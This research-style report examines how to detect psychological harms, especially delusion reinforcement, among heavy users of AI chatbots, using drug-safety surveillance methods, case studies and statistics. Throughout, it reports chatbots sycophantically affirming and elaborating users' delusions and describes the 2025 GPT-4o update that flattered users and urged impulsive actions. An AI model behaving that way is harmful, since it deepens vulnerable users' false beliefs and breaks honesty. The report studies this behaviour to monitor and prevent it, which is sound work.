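# Detecting harms concentrated among heavy users of AI chatbots

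## The problem, and what drug safety can teach

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, has 900 million weekly users, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Most reports of serious psychological harm concern a very small share of these users, and many describe long and intensive use. A severe harm that affects so few users is called a tail harm. One example is delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot strengthens a user's false, firmly held belief by affirming or elaborating on it. The people most exposed may be heavy users, meaning those in a stated top share of users, such as the top 1% by hours per week.

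Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. A drug can help nearly everyone who takes it but injure a few, and those injuries may not appear in the trials that led to its approval. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines after they go on sale. Several of its methods can be applied to chatbots, although some of the assumptions behind them do not hold there.

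### Delusions, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps regardless of the evidence against it. Psychiatrists use two diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, and both define delusions by this resistance to evidence. ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture.

Psychosis is broader. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes it as a collection of symptoms in which a person loses some contact with reality, typically with delusions and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that other people do not). Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, but also in people who never receive such a diagnosis. Lack of sleep, some medicines, alcohol and drugs can bring it on. Between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000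 develop it each year, often between their late teens and mid-20s, so any large population of young chatbot users will include some who become psychotic for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. The background rate is how often psychosis would occur among the same people without the product.

Mania is a disturbance of mood that lasts at least a week unless treatment shortens it, according to the ICD-11 description reproduced by World Of Taxonomy. The person is euphoric, irritable or expansive and has unusual energy, often with rapid speech, grandiosity, recklessness and a reduced need for sleep. Delusions of grandeur or persecution are also often present, according to the clinical reference Hopkins Guides, so a manic episode can also be psychotic. Someone who barely sleeps has more hours to talk to a chatbot, so heavy use may be a result of mania rather than a cause.

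*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports a case that shows what clinicians are worried about. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually began asking it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these beliefs. He wrote to politicians, behaved more and more erratically and entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard reads the case as support for the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The support is weak, because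 the patient was near the age at which first episodes often occur and nobody can observe what those eight weeks would have been like without the chatbot.

Journalists call such cases "AI psychosis". Neither manual recognises it as a diagnosis, and the name fits the cases badly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech common in other psychoses. The recurring themes are a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romance that the user believes is mutual. The paper's main objection to the label is that it implies AI causes the psychosis, which nobody has established. It also notes that existing categories, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already cover many of the cases, and that the public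 now applies the term to emotional dependence and to mania without psychosis.

They also see an argument for recognizing a syndrome, since a name prompts clinicians to ask about chatbots and gives researchers and regulators something to count. But researchers and regulators can count events without a new diagnosis, as long as they have a case definition, the written criteria for which events to include.

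Other researchers use more cautious names. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of a diagnosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers that one of his bipolar patients takes when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. This is an example of reverse causation, which here would mean that the illness increases chatbot use, instead of chatbot use causing or worsening the illness.

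### The proposed feedback loop

Explanations of how a chatbot might do harm usually start with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. This comes partly from training, in which companies have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards those that score well. Raters tend to favour answers that match what they already believe.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sycophantic chatbot may reinforce a user's unusual belief. Suppose a user writes that colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot agrees and elaborates fluently and confidently, and the user takes this for outside confirmation, although the idea was his own. He becomes more certain and writes again. His new message joins the context, the text from which the model generates its next answer, so that answer treats the plot as fact. The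 title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

Context carries the belief forward within a conversation, and memory features can carry it into later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models on synthetic conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher with memory than when the models worked from the conversation itself. This seemed to happen mainly because the systems compressed conversations into snippets of what the user had said, which kept the misconception but dropped the context that corrected it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, adds that a single stored item can shape answers in session after session, even when the user's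 current question does not mention it. Neither project studied delusions.

In theory, the loop does not require a gullible user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes, and this simulated user can still spiral into delusion. A chatbot restricted to true statements can produce the same result by presenting only the facts that confirm the user's view. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the chatbot and another played a user whose level of paranoia varied across conversations. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result is mainly evidence about how chatbots adapt.

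The best evidence from real users comes from Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, 390,447 messages in all, and had a language model label each message as endorsing a delusion or not. In their statistical model, every delusional message pushes up the odds that later messages will be delusional too. The push starts at a strength β and fades exponentially, so that after *n* further turns by the party under influence it has fallen to β·e^(−λn), where λ is the rate of decay. They estimated this for four pathways:

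| Pathway | Initial push, β (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot's own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The user's influence on the chatbot starts more than four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. With decay rates of 1.51 and 0.86, the user's influence falls to about 0.06 after three turns and the chatbot's to about 0.09. The chatbot's influence on itself has the largest average, roughly tripling the odds. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. On these figures, sycophancy in the narrow sense of echoing the user is only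 part of the mechanism.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway, and it matched the logs much less well. This is limited evidence for a loop. A chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, but something outside the log, such as a developing manic episode or a run of sleepless nights, could drive both. All 19 people had also been through fairly severe episodes, so the data contain no heavy users who stayed well. An experiment that deliberately fed delusions to one group would settle the question, but the researchers point out that it would be unethical.

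On this account, long conversations matter because they give the pushes time to accumulate. Moore and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the Mehta study, found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is again a correlation, and a user who is already absorbed may both declare love and keep typing. They also found that the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages.

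Chatbots do affirm delusional statements, both in the logs of real users and in tests. In one benchmark described by Au Yeung and colleagues, every model perpetuated simulated users' delusions to some degree and offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. People have also become seriously ill during periods of intensive use, but it is still a hypothesis that the affirmation caused their illness or made it worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and one a benchmark.

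Clinical counts have since begun to appear. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on one study of Vanderbilt University's medical records, which found such cases rare overall and most common in first-episode psychosis. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he grants that nobody knows. Østergaard's patient is not necessarily a counterexample, because a clean family history does not rule out vulnerability.

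### Why medicines are still watched after approval

Drug trials before approval are too small to show rare harms and too short to show slow ones. They also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence of these limits for psychiatric medicines. Most patients treated for depression at one ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial. Tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder found in about a quarter of people treated with antipsychotics, emerges only after months or years, while trials usually last weeks to months. Of 222 new treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later had a safety event (a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication),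 at a median of 4.2 years after approval.

Chatbots reach the public after less scrutiny than drugs do. Dohnány and colleagues note that the rules for medical software do not apply to general-purpose chatbots, because companies do not market them as medical products. Safety tests before release often rely on short simulated conversations, whereas real ones can run for days, and no company can test every possible input. Monitoring after release is therefore even more important for chatbots than for drugs, but so far there has been little of it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* relied on 185 self-selected accounts because no surveillance data existed.

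Drug safety offers three tools for the purpose.

Spontaneous reports are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from users, relatives or clinicians. Each describes an adverse event, which is a harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but most cases go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people used the product without trouble.

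Disproportionality analysis tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A high ratio of the first share to the second can be a signal. A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between product and harm and justifies investigation, but it is not proof. Because the ratio is based on what people report, a burst of news coverage can raise it even if the true risk has not changed.

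In sentinel surveillance, staff at a few chosen clinics or services, called sentinel sites, look for and record every case that meets a definition. This misses fewer cases than a system that waits for reports, and a site that knows how many patients it saw can calculate the rate of cases among them.

The FDA's Sentinel System has a confusingly similar name but works differently. The FDA sends a standard query to a network of organisations that hold insurance claims and health records, and they run it on their own data and send back totals. Clinicians don't look for cases. Insurance claims contain diagnoses and the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, but few symptoms. They don't record chatbot use at all, so such a network could count new diagnoses of psychosis but couldn't identify which patients had been using a chatbot.

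Even good drug surveillance has trouble detecting a harm that resembles the illness being treated. Young people with depression may become suicidal with or without treatment, so reports alone could not show that antidepressants added to the risk. The FDA established that they did by pooling 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients, in which 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Delusions in heavy chatbot users are hard to attribute to chatbots for the same reason, and there is no comparable set of trials to pool.

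### Where the comparison with a drug is weak

Chatbot use has no standard unit of dose like the milligrams in a tablet. Hours per week, the obvious substitute, counts an evening of debugging code the same as an evening of talking to the chatbot about a secret mission to save Europe. Users also decide how much to use a chatbot, and illness may lead them to use it more.

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot, rewrite its hidden instructions or switch on a memory feature without changing the product's name or telling users. Two reports six months apart may therefore concern what are in effect different products. Even full transcripts may not show which version each person used. For eight of their 19 participants, Mehta and colleagues could not tell which model had produced the messages.

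Two users of the same version also receive different responses, because a chatbot's output varies at random and depends on what the user has typed and what the system has stored about them. A pill's chemistry does not depend on what the patient says or believes. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that psychological harm from chatbots cannot be monitored directly, because it may emerge over many interactions and depends so heavily on the individual. They propose instead detecting eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's responses and tracking them over time. This could show a company that its product had become more dangerous, but not which users had been harmed.

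Finally, nobody prescribes a chatbot. A doctor who prescribes a drug can check the patient's history beforehand, note the start date and ask about side effects at the next visit. To recover some of this information, Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis or mania, asking which systems they use, for how long and at what hours of the night. The companies hold the fullest record of exposure, since their logs can include every message, far more detail than a pharmacy has about any patient. But the companies do not see the diagnosis, and the psychiatrist who makes it sees the conversations only if the patient agrees to share them.

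## Why averages and trials miss the harm, and how to find the heavy users

### How a severe harm disappears into an average

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a survey scores their well-being from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a year. The score drops by 30 points for 1,000 of them (0.1%) and rises by 0.1 points for each of the other 999,000. The gains total 99,900 points and the losses 30,000, so the mean change is (99,900 − 30,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or about +0.07. The company could truthfully report that its users were doing slightly better on average.

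A bigger survey that compares means does not solve this. The mean would have risen by 0.1 points if nobody had been harmed, and the harm reduced that rise by only 0.03 points. If changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a randomised trial would need about 1.7 million people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, which is more than the chatbot's total number of users.

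Counting the people who get much worse is far more efficient, but the sample has to contain some of them. A random sample of *n* users misses all 1,000 harmed users with probability 0.999ⁿ, so it takes about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one. If all 1,000 are in the top 1% by hours per week, they make up one in ten of the 10,000 people in that band. A random sample from the band then misses them all with probability 0.9ⁿ, and 29 people are enough for the same 95% chance.

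A single case is still weak evidence. At the background rate of 15 to 100 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, we would expect between 0.5 and 3 cases a year among 3,000 users even without any chatbot. Among 30 users we would expect 0.03 at most, so three cases among 30 heavy users would be startling, though less so if heavy users were already more prone to psychosis, as survey evidence suggests. The shortcut also assumes that the harm is in the top band, and research on alcohol and gambling gives some reason to doubt that.

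### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies rely on averages when deciding whether to release a new version of a model. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

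OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The company had run the model on fixed sets of test questions, then in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

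Averaging was only part of the problem, because ratings and usage figures can make a tail harm look like success. A user may well press thumbs-up after the chatbot praises their grand theory, and a user who stays awake to keep talking adds to the usage figures. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test could help detect a tail harm if it counted severe events and included enough heavy users, but a test on 10,000 random users would include only about 100 from the top 1% by usage.

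Nobody knows how many people the update hurt. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 86 of the 185 accounts included a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. The researchers mention the update as a possible reason, along with the introduction of memory across chats that April and the general growth in use. The withdrawn version was live for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain six months of cases by itself.

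### What a study with no cases can rule out

Suppose that a study follows *n* people and none of them comes to harm. If the true risk is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

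*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A study that finds no cases among 1,000 people is compatible with a risk of up to 0.3%, which would be 2.7 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The approximation is less accurate in small groups. For ten people it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The rule holds only if the participants resemble the users in question, the researchers follow all of them to the end, and the researchers would recognise a case if it occurred. Following everyone to the end is difficult in chatbot studies, because someone who is becoming psychotic may well stop filling in questionnaires.

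### The OpenAI and MIT study of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an investigation that looked at heavy users separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, an analysis of real usage and a randomised trial.

The usage analysis began in late 2024 and covered Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature. It compared "power users" with a control cohort, a random sample of people who used the feature. Users joined the power-user cohort if they ranked among the feature's top 1,000 users by voice messages on any single day, and they stayed in it for the rest of the study. A language model classified the conversations so that no human had to read them, which protected users' privacy. It answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking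 support or the chatbot had used a pet name. In total, the model made roughly 36 million judgements on more than 3 million conversations.

Power users set off every classifier more often than control users did, in some cases more than twice as often. The two groups differed much less in a survey with 4,076 responses, although power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

The researchers then focused on about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. On most classifiers, most of these users scored close to zero. Classifiers fired regularly only for the tenth of users with the highest rates, and for a few people a classifier fired in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked people by how often each classifier fired, not by how much they used ChatGPT, so this top tenth is not the heaviest tenth of users. Emotional engagement was very uneven even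 among people who all used the product heavily, so a group selected by volume of use alone will include many people with little emotional involvement. The classifiers' five broad themes were loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, so the study did not directly measure delusions.

For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers also fitted a trend line to each classifier's results. Most lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the rise.

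The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way to chat (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or their own choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but with slightly less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for both changes.

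When the 981 participants were divided into deciles by total time spent using the chatbot, however, the highest deciles had statistically significant falls in social contact and rises in dependence and problematic use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the full trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They also found that people who spent more time per day ended up lonelier, after adjusting for their initial loneliness.

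These results are correlations, because the researchers randomised chatbot type and topic but let participants choose how long to talk. People who began with less social contact tended to use the chatbot more (r = −0.09). Longer use was associated with a larger fall in social contact (r = −0.217), but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much contact changed. The top decile also had an unusual make-up, with the engaging voice and a free choice of topic as its most common condition.

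The trial contained hardly any heavy use by the standards of the published cases. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Even if none of the 981 participants had developed psychosis, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.3% for the whole group, about 3% for the top decile (98 people), and 26% for the top 1% (ten people). Those bounds would not cover the 1,558 recruits who did not finish.

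### What later studies add about dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used "dose" to mean how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was. They varied the dose by adjusting a model's internal activity, for example to make it express emotion or claim personal experiences more or less. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on average emotional or social health. Attachment to the chatbot was strongest at a moderate dose, rather than rising steadily with the dose.

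The same trial shows why it is useful to look at more than the average. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four patterns by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less and to want it more or less. Of the participants, 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers read as a sign of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret because random noise would also spread people across the four patterns. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the possible dependency pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

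*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, assigned people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games for three weeks. It had 183 participants and found no overall effect on social health, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Even if all 183 had used Replika and stayed well, the result would be consistent with a risk of harm of up to 1.6%, by the rule of three.

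Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The effect did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had held an account longer. This is causal evidence that ordinary use can make people slightly lonelier. It is less informative about the heaviest users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people most attached to it might have refused.

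Two studies followed people for about a year. In one, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and later surveyed 439 of them again. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and sustained intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the follow-up, and the data cannot show whether the intensive use or the lower well-being came first.

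*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults and found that people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use a year later. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained more of that link than how often they used it did. Part of the result comes from overlap between the measures, because the questionnaire on problematic use also asks about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

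As of late 2026, the trials suggest that a few weeks of light or moderate use has small average effects on mood and social life. None assigned people to use a chatbot for several hours a day for months, which would be hard to justify ethically, and none measured delusions. The case for watching heavy users therefore depends on correlations, published cases and the feedback-loop theory. The newer studies also suggest that why people use chatbots and how long they have been doing so may matter as much as daily time, so hours alone may be a poor way to define heavy use.

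### Choosing a heavy-use band

A company can rank its users by at least five measures:

| Measure | What it can pick up | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | Total exposure and time lost to other activities | Counts idle time unless a rule ends each session |
| Messages per week | Intensity of exchange; easy to count | Voice users may send many short messages, and software can send thousands |
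| Active days per month | Habit and long runs without a break | One question a day scores the same as all-day use |
| Night use | Lost sleep | Shift workers and wrong time zones |
| Longest conversation | Room for a belief to build up | Some people keep everything in one thread, and memory links short chats |

The choice of usage measure affects who counts as a heavy user. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, including 846 who had used generative AI. Those with elevated scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk had about two and a half times the odds of using it several times a day, and about twice the odds of starting six or more conversations a day. They were not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than 30 minutes, so defining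 heavy use by session length would have done a poor job of separating them from other users in this sample.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression used ChatGPT more late at night, although the data could not show why. Night use may also be a sign of the sleeplessness of mania, but only once the illness is under way.

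The argument for measuring conversation length is that chatbots' safeguards may be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged this about its own safeguards, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes.

It is sensible to use hours as the main measure, because they are the easiest to compare across products, and to repeat the analysis with the other measures. If the top 1% by hours and the top 1% by night use are mostly different people, both groups need monitoring. Where logs allow it, the company should also separate personal conversation from work.

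The definition has to be complete enough for someone else to reproduce, for example "the top 1% of adult accounts by hours of conversation over the past 28 days, where a session ends after 30 minutes of silence". The company should also publish the number of hours at which the band begins, because if everyone's use doubles, the top 1% is still the top 1% and outsiders can't see the change. The length of the window matters too. OpenAI's power-user rule admitted people after a single busy day, which helps catch sudden binges but also includes people who never repeat them.

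Each company sees only the use of its own chatbots, so someone who divides six hours a day among three companies' chatbots may look like a moderate user to each. Researchers and clinicians therefore have to use surveys and clinical interviews to ask about total use.

### Reporting results by band

Three measures describe how a harm relates to use. The risk in a band is the number of cases divided by the number of users in it. The band's share of cases is its number of cases divided by the total across all bands. The concentration curve ranks users from heaviest to lightest, with the percentage of users counted so far on the horizontal axis and the percentage of all cases found among them on the vertical axis. If use made no difference to risk, the curve would be a diagonal line. The more the cases cluster among heavy users, the more steeply it rises at the left.

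Here are two invented patterns, each with a million users and 1,000 cases:

| Band, by hours per week | Users | Concentrated: cases (risk) | Spread out: cases (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 250 (0.28%) | 200 (0.22%) |
| Remaining 90% | 900,000 | 150 (0.017%) | 750 (0.083%) |

The concentrated curve reaches 60% of cases after the first 1% of users and 85% after the first 10%, compared with 5% and 25% for the spread-out curve. The overall rate is one in a thousand for both, so a report that gave only that rate would not show the difference.

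Risk and share can also point in different directions. In the spread-out pattern the heaviest users are six times as likely to come to harm as the lightest, yet 95% of the cases are outside the top 1%. If a band contains a fraction *f* of users, and their risk is *R* times that of everyone else, its share of cases is

share = *fR* / (*fR* + 1 − *f*)

Heavy users account for more than half of the harm only when *R*, their risk relative to everyone else's, exceeds (1 − *f*)/*f*, where *f* is their fraction of all users. The top 10% of users would need more than 9 times everyone else's risk, and the top 1% would need more than 99 times.

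### The prevention paradox

Public health researchers have known for decades that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk, which they call the prevention paradox. Among adolescents, the bottom 90% of drinkers by alcohol intake accounted for most alcohol-related problems, according to research cited in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*.

Gambling shows a similar pattern. In Australia in 2015, 1.1% of people were problem gamblers, 2.6% were at moderate risk and 4.2% were at low risk, according to *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments*. The two milder groups outnumbered the problem gamblers by about six to one, so most of the harm fell on those groups unless the average problem gambler suffered more than six times as much harm as the average person in them.

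The paradox is weaker for severe harms. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, found most of the total harm among lower-risk gamblers but the most severe harm mainly among problem gamblers. *The effectiveness of brief personalized normative feedback in reducing alcohol-related problems* cites a study by Rossow which found that the paradox held to a lesser extent for heavy drinking sessions and acute harms. Critics of the paradox's use in gambling research also object that a low threshold for harm can produce it by counting trivial regrets together with severe harms. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* adds that the calculation makes sense only for a distinct event that either happens or does not. A hospital admission for psychosis meets that test better than "feeling more dependent on ChatGPT".

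This gives some reason to expect delusions to be more concentrated among heavy users than loneliness is, but the chatbot data so far do not settle the question. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 47% of the people who used AI several times a day had elevated scores for psychosis risk, compared with 26% of the rest. But these frequent users made up only 13% of the sample and 22% of the people with elevated scores, so a system that watched only frequent users would have missed the other 78%. The scores were based on symptoms reported in a questionnaire, not a diagnosis, and the survey could not show what had caused the symptoms.

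The accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* also do not settle whether harm is concentrated among heavy users. Raters found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts (23%). This may be an undercount, because the form for relatives did not ask about hours of use, and relatives who did not mention them may not have known. "Intensive" does not correspond to any stated share of users.

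To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need cases found with equal effort at every level of use. Suppose a group of clinics identifies 20 patients whose delusions involved a chatbot, without selecting for heavy use, and obtains their usage records. We would expect about 12 of the patients to be in the top 1% of users if the harm is concentrated, and one if it is spread out. Five or more would be very unlikely if the harm is spread out, and four or fewer would be very unlikely if it is concentrated, so even 20 cases could distinguish patterns this different. The records should cover the months before the first symptoms, because the symptoms themselves could increase use.

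The alternative is to sample users and look for cases among them. The lightest users need the largest sample, even though their risk is lowest, because there are so many of them. Suppose the concentrated pattern is true and researchers examine 1,000 people from each band. They would expect about 60 cases in the top 1%, three in the next band and probably none among the lightest users. But by the rule of three, finding no cases in 1,000 light users is still consistent with a risk as high as 0.3%. Across 900,000 light users, that could be 2,700 cases, more than four times the number in the top band. To show that light users have fewer cases than the heavy users' 600, researchers would need to examine about 4,500 light users and find no cases.

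What a company should do depends on how risk rises with use. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, concludes that measures aimed at everyone may work well when risk rises steadily with consumption, or rises early and then levels off. For chatbots, either pattern would favour making the model less sycophantic for all users. If risk stays near zero until use becomes extreme, checks that begin after several hours of conversation could prevent many cases of harm without disturbing most users.

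## Defining a case and collecting reports

To learn whether harm is concentrated among heavy users, researchers need to agree beforehand on what a case is, so that they can count cases the same way in every usage band. Studies of digital mental health products have a poor record on this. The *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), cites a review that found only 26% of trials reported adverse events in their main results paper. The trials were also inconsistent about the seriousness of events (how bad they were), their relatedness (whether the product caused them) and their expectedness (whether they were a known risk).

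A case definition should treat seriousness separately and should not require that the chatbot caused the harm. A single report can rarely show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, and investigators can assess this later with more evidence. *Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal for monitoring such harms, also counts a bad outcome if it is associated in time with use, whatever its cause.

### A definition of delusion reinforcement

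The definition below has four conditions, and a person counts as a case only if all of them hold.

1. The person firmly holds a false belief despite the evidence against it, and the belief is not normal in the person's culture.
2. The person conversed with a chatbot that the report identifies.
3. The chatbot affirmed the belief or elaborated on it.
4. Within 30 days of such a reply, the person became more certain of the belief, extended it or began to act on it.

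The second condition excludes many people. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of them, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. Including this last group would have doubled the number of cases from 28 to 56.

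The third condition excludes some people who used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues also sorted their 28 cases by the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in three. In six, it was the object of the delusion. A man who believes that a chatbot is spying on him belongs in this last group, but he is a case of delusion reinforcement only if the chatbot agreed with him. No patient fitted the fourth type, "coauthor", in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many exchanges. This type would be hard to recognise without the transcript, which medical notes seldom include.

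The 30-day window in the fourth condition is a compromise, because a longer window catches slower changes but also includes more coincidences. If 70% of people in their twenties use a chatbot in a given month, about 70% of those who develop psychosis will have used one in the month before, even if chatbots are harmless. The window therefore starts when a chatbot's reply affirms the belief, rather than whenever the person uses a chatbot.

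Each case then needs a severity grade:

- Grade 1: distress, with daily life intact.
- Grade 2: loss of a job, a home, a relationship or a large sum of money, or a need for urgent medical care.
- Grade 3: admission to hospital, arrest, or serious harm to the person or someone else.
- Grade 4: death.

It also needs a level of certainty, which depends on the evidence for each condition:

| Level | Evidence of the delusion | Evidence of the chatbot's replies | Evidence of timing |
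|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A clinician assessed the person | A reviewer read them in the chat log | Dated messages and a dated change in the person |
| Probable | Someone saw the person reject contrary evidence | Someone who read them describes them in detail | The reporter gives at least the month |
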